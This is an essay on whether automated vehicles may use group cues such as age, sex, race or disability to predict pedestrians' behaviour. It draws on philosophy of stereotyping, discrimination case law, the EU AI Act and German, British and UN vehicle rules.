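A car might slow for a child who has turned toward the road. At a crosswalk, the same car might drive on when a man wants to cross, because men are said to wait. That generalisation may be false, since men in Austin broke the crossing rules more often than women, but suppose it is true somewhere. Men there step out 1 time in 1,000 and women 2 times in 1,000. If a pedestrian then makes a movement that is 7 times as likely from someone about to step out as from someone who is not, the chance of stepping out becomes 0.7% for a man and 1.4% for a woman, and a car that brakes at a 1% threshold brakes only for the woman.

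| Where the wrong might lie | Slowing for the child | Driving past the man |
|---|---|---|
| In bad generalising (Schauer) | Allowed | Allowed if accurate and nothing better is available |
| In ignoring the individual (Eidelson, Lippert-Rasmussen) | Allowed if the car keeps watching | Wrong if the car ignores how he moves |
| In too little evidence for the stakes (Basu, Bolinger, Moss) | Little evidence needed | Much more needed, since an error could injure him |
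| In demeaning someone (Hellman) | Allowed | Probably allowed for men in general, wrong for Black men |
| In harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Allowed, since it protects the child | Hard to justify, since he bears the risk and others save seconds |
| In compounding injustice (Hellman) | Allowed | Wrong if the group waits because drivers have long refused to stop |
| In blame without individualised evidence (Thomson) | Does not apply | Does not strictly apply, since nobody blames him |

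Every position allows the car to slow for the child, so a designer can defend slowing without settling these disputes. The positions differ about the man. Hellman's account depends on which group he belongs to, the harm account mostly on what happens to him, and Schauer's on how good the statistics are. If the car has watched the man for two seconds and uses what it saw, Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen have few remaining objections, even though the car still drives on.

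The positions about evidence also don't explain why even a perfect prediction that the man will wait is a poor reason to make him wait. A manager who gives the worst shifts to whoever complains least is exploiting people's patience, however well the manager predicts complaints. If the law gives the man the right to go first, he keeps that right even if he is willing to wait. The car can use the prediction to estimate how likely a collision is if it drives on, but not to decide whose turn it is.

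Perhaps no single account can cover all of this. In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Beeghly argues that the wrongs of stereotyping tend to occur together, but that none is present in every case. Puddifoot (2026), reviewing the book, finds this compelling but worries that it gives people no tools for settling disputes about particular cases. Someone who accepts Beeghly's view must still decide, for example, whether harm alone is enough to wrong the man at the crosswalk when nothing demeans him. It probably is enough on a road, because the harm there is a collision.

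### Whether a machine can wrong someone by predicting

Some of these positions concern beliefs, which a car may not have. Ma and Valton think this matters less than it seems. They treat a belief as a state that disposes an agent to reason and act as if something were true, and many systems have such states. Readers who object to calling these states beliefs can call them "belief-like".

Their main example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8. It gave Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies, a 3. One of the two authors finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other does not share that intuition for a case in which nobody ever acted on the score or learned of it. They also leave open whether the wrongdoer would be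 the software or the people who built and used it.

Enoch and Spectre would say that the score alone wronged nobody. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, they consider a party guest who asks you for a drink because your race makes him think you work for the caterer. They argue that his belief doesn't wrong you, although it feels as if it does, because beliefs in themselves never wrong anyone. If they are right about people's beliefs, software's predictions don't in themselves wrong anyone either.

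Quanbeck defends a middle position in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, arguing that beliefs can wrong people but *credences*, or degrees of confidence, cannot, because only beliefs have the right connection to inquiry and blame. Most trajectory models produce something like credences. By this standard, a car that estimates a 0.7% chance that a man will step out, and keeps watching him, does not wrong him. A car that settles on "he will wait" and plans without considering other possibilities comes much closer to having a belief, and engineers already have a safety reason to avoid that design.

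Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that if a model performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, the model itself can be open to moral criticism, whatever its later effects. Their argument doesn't require machines to have beliefs. The car that relies on leg movements, and so gets no information about wheelchair users, would be open to this criticism even before it was used on the road. The criticism concerns a pattern across many predictions, so it doesn't imply that any one estimate wrongs the person it describes.

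Whether a bare prediction can wrong someone matters little in practice for a car, because the car acts on its predictions within a fraction of a second. The people who chose its data and thresholds can answer for what it does, but the person it passes may never learn that there is anything to answer for. A man can see that a car didn't stop for him, but he can't tell from this that it would have stopped for a woman. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025), Milano and Prunkl argue that profiling can deprive people of what they need to make sense of their own experience.

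## What discrimination law says about accurate generalisations

A judge deciding a lawsuit has to rule on whether an accurate generalisation wrongs someone, a question philosophers can leave open. In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees and ran its own pension fund. Men and women who retired at the same age, with the same salary and length of service, got the same monthly pension. Because women would draw their pensions for a few years longer on average, the Department required them to contribute 14.84% more of their pay than men did.

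The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) that the city's Department of Water and Power broke the law by requiring women to contribute more than men to its pension plan. Both sides agreed that women live longer on average. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against "any individual" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Many women at the Department would die younger than the average man, after paying extra for years and getting nothing for it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying someone whom it doesn't fit.

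The Department could not tell in advance which women those would be. Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both allow the use of a group average when nothing better is available, so they might have let the Department charge women more, at least if it had first considered facts such as smoking. Stevens noted that smoking might explain much of the difference between the sexes, but his ruling did not depend on it. Under Title VII, an employer may not use sex to predict individual risks, even when it has no other way to predict them.

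The Department also argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Stevens replied that people with lower risks always subsidise people with higher ones in group insurance, as when unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions. He added that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races too, and that nobody could reasonably read Title VII as allowing lower take-home pay for one race because of them. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in part, thought it "only rational" to let employers rely on tables that insurers had used since at least 1843 and had repeatedly verified. The tables were accurate and the majority didn't dispute them, but Congress had not given employers a defence under Title VII for showing that one sex costs more than the other.

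### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Manhart* was about *direct discrimination* (*disparate treatment* in American law), which means treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic. Stevens's test was whether the treatment would have been different "but for that person's sex". Paired tests of software work in much the same way.

*Indirect discrimination*, or *disparate impact*, happens when an organisation applies the same rule to everybody but the rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Baroness Hale, a judge in the House of Lords, gave the example of an employer who gives applicants a heavy-lifting test that far more men than women will pass. The test is lawful if the job requires heavy lifting, but not otherwise. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), after a power company had required school diplomas and test scores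 that it could not link to job performance.

Accuracy is therefore a much better defence against a claim of indirect discrimination than against one of direct discrimination. An employer can defend a lifting test that fewer women pass by showing that it measures what the job needs. An employer who rejects women because fewer of them can lift the load has no such defence, however accurate the statistics. Similarly, it would be indirect discrimination if a car relied on leg movements to predict what pedestrians will do, and so never braked early for wheelchair users, but direct discrimination if it recognised wheelchairs and braked later for them.

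The US government has largely abandoned the rule on disparate impact. In an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

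An executive order cannot repeal a statute, though. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too, so employees and tenants can still sue. People cannot sue a federally funded programme over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce the regulations that prohibit it. Direct discrimination remains illegal under all three statutes. A company that removes race from a model but keeps proxies for race now faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024.

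### Roma travellers at Prague Airport

In July 2001 British immigration officers began to interview passengers at Prague Airport before they flew to the United Kingdom. They aimed to stop people who meant to claim asylum on arrival, and the vast majority of Czech asylum seekers were Roma. A Roma observer from the European Roma Rights Centre watched most of the flights on 51 days in early 2002. Officers turned away 68 of 78 Roma passengers (87%) and 14 of 6,170 others (0.2%).

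The Centre also ran a small paired test with real travellers. Officers let a young non-Roma woman through after five minutes. They refused a young Roma woman with a similar income and plans, after asking her to prove things they had accepted without proof from the first woman.

Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal thought this was lawful, because the officers had treated Roma differently for being likely to seek asylum, not for being Roma. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed in 2004 and declared the operation discriminatory. Hale wrote that the officers knew whom to treat more sceptically "because they were Roma", and that once someone acts on racial grounds, a good reason makes no difference. She agreed with the third appeal judge, who had written that an officer in this position "applied a stereotype; though one which may very likely be true". The Race Relations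 Act 1976 had no general defence of justification for direct discrimination.

Hale also pointed out that such policies invite the statistical mistake of inferring that nearly all Roma are asylum seekers because nearly all asylum seekers are Roma. Suppose 20 of the passengers the observer counted had meant to claim asylum, and 19 of them were Roma. Roma would then make up 95% of the asylum seekers, but only 24% of the Roma passengers would be asylum seekers. A refusal rate of 87% would be far too high even if officers were free to use the group-based prior.

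The officers were not free to use the group-based prior, even in the first minute, when they had little else to go on. Lord Carswell wrote that they had to question everyone alike until something about an individual gave them reason to go further. Hale conceded that many people would think this "contrary to common sense".

As an exception, the Act let a minister authorise immigration officers to discriminate by ethnic or national origin, whether or not the generalisation behind the discrimination was accurate. Shortly before the operation began, a minister had done so for a list of groups that included Roma. The government said the officers in Prague were not using this authorisation, so the Lords did not have to decide whether it would have protected them. Hale thought that a law authorising such discrimination would conflict with Britain's international obligations. The Equality Act 2010,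 which replaced the 1976 Act, keeps a similar exception for immigration control.

### Young men and weak beer

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which binds governments, leaves more room for statistics about the sexes than Title VII does. In the 1970s Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2% alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21, which the state defended as a road-safety measure. In the Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Justice William Brennan wrote that a law may distinguish between the sexes if this serves an important aim and is "substantially related" to achieving it. The Court accepted that safety was important enough, but struck the law down because sex predicted too poorly who was dangerous.

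Oklahoma's most relevant evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence of alcohol, compared with 0.18% of women. The ratio is 11, slightly more than the tenfold difference between children and adults in the invented kerb example. Brennan nevertheless called the fit "unduly tenuous". He wrongly described the 2% as a correlation, but his objection doesn't depend on that word. The state restricted all the men in this age group to reach the 2% whom police had arrested. A car that slows for every child takes nothing away from the many who would have stayed on the pavement.

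Brennan also doubted the arrest figures, because police may have arrested reckless young men and escorted the women home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City found alcohol in the blood of 14.6% of male drivers under 20 and 11.5% of female ones, a much smaller gap than in the arrests. The survey also found that 78% of drivers under 20 were male. If that was true across the state, there were about 3.5 young men on the road for every young woman, and this alone would reduce the male-to-female arrest ratio from 11 to about 3 when measured per driver.

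The law was also badly designed for its purpose. It banned sales to young men but did not ban them from drinking, so a 19-year-old man could drink beer that an 18-year-old woman had bought for him.

In a footnote, Brennan pointed out that if statistics were enough, as the state argued, a state could let only Black teenagers drink. A national survey had found moderate-to-heavy or heavy drinking among 15.2% of Black teenagers, 25.3% of White teenagers and 28.1% of American Indian teenagers. Several states had made it a crime to sell alcohol to American Indians, and most had repealed those laws by the time of the case.

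A later ruling about alimony in Alabama, *Orr v. Orr* (1979), is closer to the situation of a car with good sensors. Only husbands could owe alimony, and the state defended this partly by arguing that wives were more often in need. According to the extract in Oregon State University's *Equal Protection*, the Court answered that judges already held a hearing about each couple's finances, so there was no reason to use sex as a proxy for need. By the same reasoning, a car that has already measured how fast a pedestrian walks has no good reason to estimate that speed from the pedestrian's sex.

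### Sex in insurance prices

Insurers, by contrast, can seldom predict what will happen to one customer. A 2004 European Union directive banned them from charging men and women different prices, but let member states permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor and accurate, published data supported them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) records that every member state allowed such differences for at least one type of insurance. Belgium allowed them only for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the Belgian law, and in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive's exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

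The Court reasoned that an exemption that could last indefinitely was incompatible with the directive's aim. The legislature had chosen equal premiums as that aim and had treated men and women as comparable for that purpose. This reasoning was narrower than the result might suggest, because the Court did not hold that accurate statistics can never justify different prices.

Kokott (2010), the advocate general who advised the judges before they decided *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had urged the Court to go further. She argued that statistics alone cannot justify direct discrimination by sex. In her view, life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, drugs and exercise, and insurers were using sex as a "substitute criterion" for such things because it was easy to record. She compared this to basing medical insurance premiums on skin colour because it affects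 the risk of skin cancer, a practice she thought obviously unacceptable. If her argument is right, neither better data nor a time limit would have justified the exemption.

The ruling left open what insurers could do with facts that correlate with sex. The Commission's guidelines let insurers use such facts if they are true risk factors "in their own right". Insurers may therefore charge more for a car with a large engine, even though men tend to drive such cars. They may not charge drivers by height or weight, because body size has no bearing on accidents except as a sign of sex. The same test is useful for sorting the proxies in the kerb example, where walking speed is like engine size and the rucksack is like body size.

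The Commission also lets insurers record a customer's sex to interpret other evidence. For example, a family history of breast cancer affects a woman's risk differently from a man's. In terms of Bayes' rule, the insurer must use the same prior for men and women, but may give the same evidence a different likelihood ratio for each sex.

### Why age and disability differ

Kokott distinguished sex from age because people's age changes naturally over their lives. The Commission similarly regarded two people of different ages as not being in a comparable situation for life insurance. It noted that EU law did not then regulate the use of age or disability in insurance, and that a proposed directive would still have allowed their use.

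American courts have been even more tolerant of generalisations about age. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at 50. Robert Murgia was fit to work and had passed a rigorous medical examination four months before he had to retire. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the rule in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), six months before it struck down Oklahoma's beer law. It accepted the general decline of fitness with age as enough to justify the rule. The Court reasoned that older people had not suffered the same history of unequal treatment as racial minorities, and that everyone who lives a normal lifespan reaches old age.

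Private employers face a stricter test under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), an airline wanted its flight engineers to retire at 60 for passenger safety. The Supreme Court ruled against the airline, holding that such an employer must show either that substantially all people over the limit would be unable to do the job safely, or that testing them individually is impossible or highly impractical. This rule is the closest of these to an engineer's test for a safety-critical system, because it makes the use of group membership depend on whether individual evidence is available.

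The table compares what a government may do under the US Constitution with how Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats direct discrimination in services and public functions:

| Characteristic | US government | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Only if necessary for a compelling aim | No general defence |
| Sex | Only if closely related to an important aim | No general defence |
| Age | If rationally related to a legitimate aim | Lawful if a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim; under-18s have no claim |
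| Disability | If rationally related to a legitimate aim | No defence for treating someone worse because of a disability; treating disabled people better is lawful |

Both systems have exceptions that the table leaves out. For instance, British law permits some single-sex services, and the Americans with Disabilities Act is much stricter than the US Constitution.

British law permits a system to take extra care around children. Section 28 of the Act excludes under-18s from the ban on age discrimination in services, so a child could not use that ban to object to special treatment. An adult could argue in principle that the child got better treatment because of age, but section 13 allows age discrimination that is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A few seconds' delay to avoid hitting a child would surely qualify.

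Section 13 also provides that a person who isn't disabled cannot claim discrimination merely because somebody treats disabled people more favourably. Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Equal treatment can leave a disabled person worse off, for example when a crossing signal gives everyone the same six seconds. The law treats race more symmetrically. Hale noted that it is as discriminatory to treat White people less favourably than Black people as the reverse. A protective use of race could therefore be unlawful where a protective use of disability would not be.

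### Sex in a risk score

Courts have sometimes allowed the use of a group cue, but mostly when the challenge did not rely on equality law. A judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that rated him a high risk. The report came from COMPAS, the same software that scored Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, partly because it took his sex into account and partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

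In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average, and the court found that considering sex therefore makes the risk score more accurate.

There is good evidence that accounting for sex can make risk scores more accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that in Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a score that ignores sex can overstate the danger from women. Removing sex from the score would have helped men like Loomis while giving women scores that were too high. But nobody had yet tested COMPAS on offenders in Wisconsin. The court required future reports to warn judges of this, and of studies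 suggesting that the software might disproportionately classify minorities as high-risk.

The ruling is weaker support for using sex in sentencing than it first appears. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the six-year sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis also did not argue that the score violated equal protection, so the court did not have to apply the test from *Craig*. If it had applied that test, a man who would never reoffend could have made the same complaint as the woman in Los Angeles who would die young.

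### Apparent ethnicity in immigration stops

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Border Patrol had stopped a car in southern California only because the three people in it looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held that their appearance alone did not justify the stop. But as SCOTUSblog recounts, Justice Lewis Powell also wrote that people of Mexican ancestry were likely enough to be foreign nationals "to make Mexican appearance a relevant factor" among others.

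The justices relied on the government's claim that the country had between 1 and 12 million unauthorised migrants, 85% of them Mexican. A patrol needs to know what share of people who look Mexican are unauthorised, but the 85% is the share of unauthorised migrants who are Mexican. Treating one as the other is the mistake Hale later warned about. To calculate the first share from the second, the Court needed the total number of unauthorised migrants, which the government knew only to within a factor of twelve.

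Fifty years later, the Court's conclusion helped the government in Los Angeles. In July 2025 a federal judge barred immigration agents there from stopping people solely because of any combination of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, presence at a place such as a bus stop or car wash, and type of work (University of Cincinnati Law Review, *Examining Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo Through the Students for Fair Admissions*, 2025). An appeals court left the order largely in place. On 8 September, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended it in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) until the appeal and any further review are over.

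The majority gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his own vote. Stanford Law School's *Whose Common Sense?* quotes his statement that apparent ethnicity alone cannot create reasonable suspicion but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others. He thought the four circumstances together could be enough.

Kavanaugh put the share of people in the Los Angeles area who were there illegally at about 10%. About half of the area's residents are Latino. Even if everyone there illegally were Latino, four in five Latino residents would be there lawfully, so looking Latino would at most double the probability that someone was there illegally. Other factors, such as speaking Spanish or working in one of a few trades, add less than they seem to because they often occur in the same people. An agent who treated each factor as independent evidence would badly overestimate the chance that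 a Latino car washer was in the country illegally.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. News From The States quotes her warning that the government had all but declared Latinos in low-wage jobs "fair game to be seized at any time". The two sides disagreed about how much the stops burdened people and about the evidence. Kavanaugh described the stops as typically brief for anyone lawfully in the country, while Sotomayor described agents seizing people at work and holding them until they could prove their status.

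Kavanaugh also doubted that the plaintiffs had the right to seek such a broad order, since they could not show that agents would stop them again. Sotomayor answered that further encounters were likely because agents were targeting their workplaces. Dorf on Law's *Working While Brown is the New Driving While Black* (2025) finds her answer convincing, and it seems right on the facts. Reason (2025) published a different objection, that Kavanaugh's opinion conflicts with the principle that government must be colour-blind, which the Court had relied on in 2023 when it ended racial preferences in university admissions.

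In December 2025, Kavanaugh wrote in a separate case about the National Guard in Illinois that officers must not base immigration stops inside the country on race or ethnicity. He was writing only for himself, and the sentence, though it sounds like a retreat, doesn't clearly rule out using ethnicity as one factor among several.

### What a private car owes a pedestrian

These laws mostly cover particular relationships. Title VII protects employees, the Equal Protection Clause binds governments, and the EU's directive applies to people buying goods and services. A man waiting at the kerb has none of these relationships with an approaching car.

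In Britain, section 29 of the Equality Act prohibits a service provider from discriminating against a person who requires the service. A driverless taxi company could therefore probably not refuse passengers because of their race. But a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a taxi doesn't require the service, so the Act would probably give them no claim if the company's cars yielded less to Black people. The answer might differ for a police car, because public authorities must not discriminate when they carry out public functions. American civil rights statutes have a similar gap, since they cover matters such as jobs, housing, contracts and access to hotels and restaurants.

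The car's owner or operator does owe the pedestrian reasonable care under the law of negligence, and a court may fault a driver for failing to use a group-based prior. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car doing about 50 mph hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus on a country road in Scotland. The Scottish courts found the driver negligent because he had seen the bus and should have slowed down in case a child ran out. The UK Supreme Court divided the responsibility equally between him and the girl.

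But negligence law compensates people for injury, and the gaps in Portland and Austin were mostly in who had to wait. A Black man who waited two extra seconds at every crossing would have no injury to sue over. Even after a collision, he would have to show that the car drove without reasonable care for his safety. Evidence that it would have stopped for somebody else would help him little unless it helped prove that the car could and should have stopped for him. Any duty to yield equally would therefore have to come from rules written for automated vehicles.

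### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some group predictions directly, whatever the relationship between the parties. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sorting by age, sex or disability. A system that infers other sensitive or protected characteristics from biometric data generally counts as *high-risk*, so its developers must manage risks, check their data for bias and provide for human oversight. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which engineers may need to test whether a system works equally well for everyone.

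The Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It permits software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. A tool like COMPAS, which considers a defendant's criminal record and informs a judge, would probably count as high-risk rather than banned. A program that flagged airline passengers as likely attackers from their nationality and age alone would be much harder to defend.

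The Act largely exempts cars, which already need official approval before sale under separate EU legislation. Article 2 applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in such products, and the bans are not among them. Read literally, the Act would allow a pedestrian detector that counts as a safety component of a car to sort people by race, though a regulator seems very unlikely to approve one knowingly. The Act does require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules for vehicles.

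## Writing the rule for automated vehicles

The EU's AI Act largely exempts cars, and equality law seldom covers how cars behave around pedestrians, so limits on how driving software uses group cues have to come mainly from vehicle approval and traffic law. Lawmakers can restrict the software's inputs, for example by forbidding it to classify people by sex. They can also regulate the car's actions, such as by requiring it to slow down near children. Or they can leave both to the manufacturer and regulate outcomes, such as how often the cars injure people in each group.

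### The York workshop

In November 2019, 20 people from universities, industry and government met in York at the request of the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. They discussed whether automated vehicles should detect and act on characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020) reports that they concluded cars could not yet do this, and that accurate trajectory prediction was a better way to avoid hitting people.

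The workshop participants wanted government to specify outcomes and leave the inputs to manufacturers. One of their examples of a good outcome is that every pedestrian has time to finish crossing the road. A car can achieve this by waiting until the road is clear, without classifying a slow walker as old or disabled. They also worried that cues such as a wheelchair are imperfect. Many disabled people don't use a wheelchair, so a car that gave extra time only to wheelchair users would miss them.

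Preferring trajectory prediction doesn't remove group cues, because a predictor that uses camera images can learn to use those cues without group labels. The claim that cars could not detect protected characteristics was also doubtful for age, since Waymo had already described a car that recognised schoolchildren and took extra care around them.

The workshop participants also concluded that cars should make everyone safer and "not target specific people for better safety outcomes". Taken strictly, this would stop a car from slowing down more for a child than for an adult. But the participants left it to the courts to decide whether treatment that makes someone safer can still be discriminatory, and thought rules on inputs might become useful once cars were more sophisticated.

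### Germany's ban on weighing lives

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, which published its rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the rules forbid any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In 2021 the German parliament put a similar ban into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a car cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk.

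These bans do not settle whether a car may use age to predict what someone will do. A car that compares the harm from different manoeuvres might calculate, for each person:

weighted harm = chance of hitting them × severity of the injury × weight given to that person

The bans require a car to give equal weight to injuries to different people. When a car predicts that a child will run into the road, it raises its estimate of the chance of hitting the child, not the weight it gives to the child's injury. It also does this while it still has time to slow down. In Santa Monica, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented any injury.

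In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car that cannot avoid a collision should hit a child or an older person. He answered that cars should not make decisions based on personal characteristics such as age. Outside that context, his answer would also forbid a car from slowing down because someone is a child, which German law requires. Section 3(2a) of the traffic code, as published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz), requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. The EU regulation makes automated cars obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in, so in Germany a car must take age into account when it chooses its speed. It must still ignore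 age if it ever has to choose whom to hit.

Whether a car may use age to predict the severity of an injury is a harder question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car must hit one of two people, and the impact would kill the older one 8% of the time and the younger one 2% of the time. A car that gives both lives the same weight and minimises expected deaths will always hit the younger person. The German code seems to forbid this, because it bars any distinction by age. The EU regulation bars only weighting, and also states that a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should take into account "the vulnerability of road users involved". This phrase may refer only to the difference between pedestrians and people inside cars, but the regulation doesn't specify that.

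The bans also do not apply when a car shifts risk from one person to another before an accident becomes unavoidable. A car passing between a child on one pavement and a man on the other might move half a metre toward the man to give the child more room. Nobody is about to be hit, but the man now bears a little more risk because of his age.

### Britain's draft safety principles

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten principles that ministers would have to consider when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The wording is a draft and may change. Under Principle 6, which concerns outcomes, vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 concerns actions, and under it vehicles should be considerate around children, older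 adults and disabled people, among others.

A car could satisfy both principles by slowing down for children and driving no faster past anyone else. If its extra care for children put others at more risk, principle 6 would allow some of that added risk, but the draft doesn't specify how much would be disproportionate. The draft sets no numerical safety target, partly because the first fleets will be too small to provide enough data.

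The word "group" is also unclear. When the Department first proposed a principle on fairness, it gave cyclists and pedestrians as examples of groups. A manufacturer could therefore check that its cars are safe for cyclists and never check whether they yield less to people with dark skin. Naming race, sex, age and disability in principle 6 would fix this.

Under Principle 10, any data from human drivers that manufacturers use should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. This would filter out illegal failures to yield, like some of those in Austin, but not lawful ones like those in Portland.

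Disabled people seem to have had little say in the draft. The Department for Transport's breakdown of the 65 organisations that responded to its earlier call for evidence lists no disability groups, although some of the 11 safety and road-user groups may represent disabled people. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American advocacy organisation, published a brief in 2022 on disability bias in autonomous vehicles. The organisation wants developers to train and test their cars on a wide range of disabled pedestrians, involve disabled people in the design, and ensure that collision software does not treat disabled people's lives as worth less.

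More data may not be enough. Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive-design research centre in Toronto, tested driving models on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In simulation, the models drove into her. After developers trained them on more examples of people in wheelchairs, the models did so with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users travel forwards and the models had learned an average that was accurate for the group but dangerous for her.

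### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 binds places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose whether to put the other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, into their own law. Regulation 185 still has to be formally adopted, which will happen after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July.

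Both texts require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes general requirements from a draft of the Global Technical Regulation, such as the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no numerical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the draft of Regulation 185 includes an annex that lists the behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

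A car can meet an overall safety standard and still make some people less safe. Suppose all pedestrians start with the same risk, and automated cars reduce it by 20% for 95% of them but double it for the other 5%. The total risk still falls by 14%. The EU regulation of 2022 has this weakness because it defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" compared with manually driven vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests in the draft regulation focused mainly on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists too little.

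Regulators could address this in the guidance that will accompany the UN rules, for example by asking manufacturers to report safety separately for different groups. The guidance is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

### Assumptions about how people move

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists what a vehicle's safety model should make assumptions about, such as how fast other road users might move, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to react. These assumptions matter more to a forecast than any of the principles above. The standard leaves others to set the values, so a developer could choose different ones for different groups.

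Suppose that a pedestrian is standing two metres from a car's path. If the car is always to be able to stop in time or get past first, its speed must not exceed:

maximum speed = 2 × deceleration × (time the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path − car's reaction time)

This ignores the length of the car, so a pedestrian could still run into its side. With the braking figures assumed for Santa Monica (half a second to react, then 7 metres per second squared), a car that assumes the pedestrian might cover the two metres at 3 metres per second can drive at only about 5 mph. If it assumes 2 metres per second, it can drive at about 16 mph. A developer who assumes that anyone might sprint into the road therefore has to make the car drive very slowly past every kerb where someone is standing. Assuming the lower speed for adults would let the car pass them faster, but a child whom the software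 mistakes for an adult would lose most of the protection.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires cars that park themselves to keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This cautious assumption gives everyone the margin that suits a small child, so the software doesn't have to guess anyone's age. It is practical in a car park, where the regulation limits speed to 30 km/h, but it could make cars very slow on a main road. Because the definition depends on what the system can detect, regulators should make sure that a poor sensor doesn't lead to a less demanding standard.

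| Rule | What it mainly governs | Could a car slow more for an apparent child? |
|---|---|---|
| York workshop's advice | Outcomes | Discouraged |
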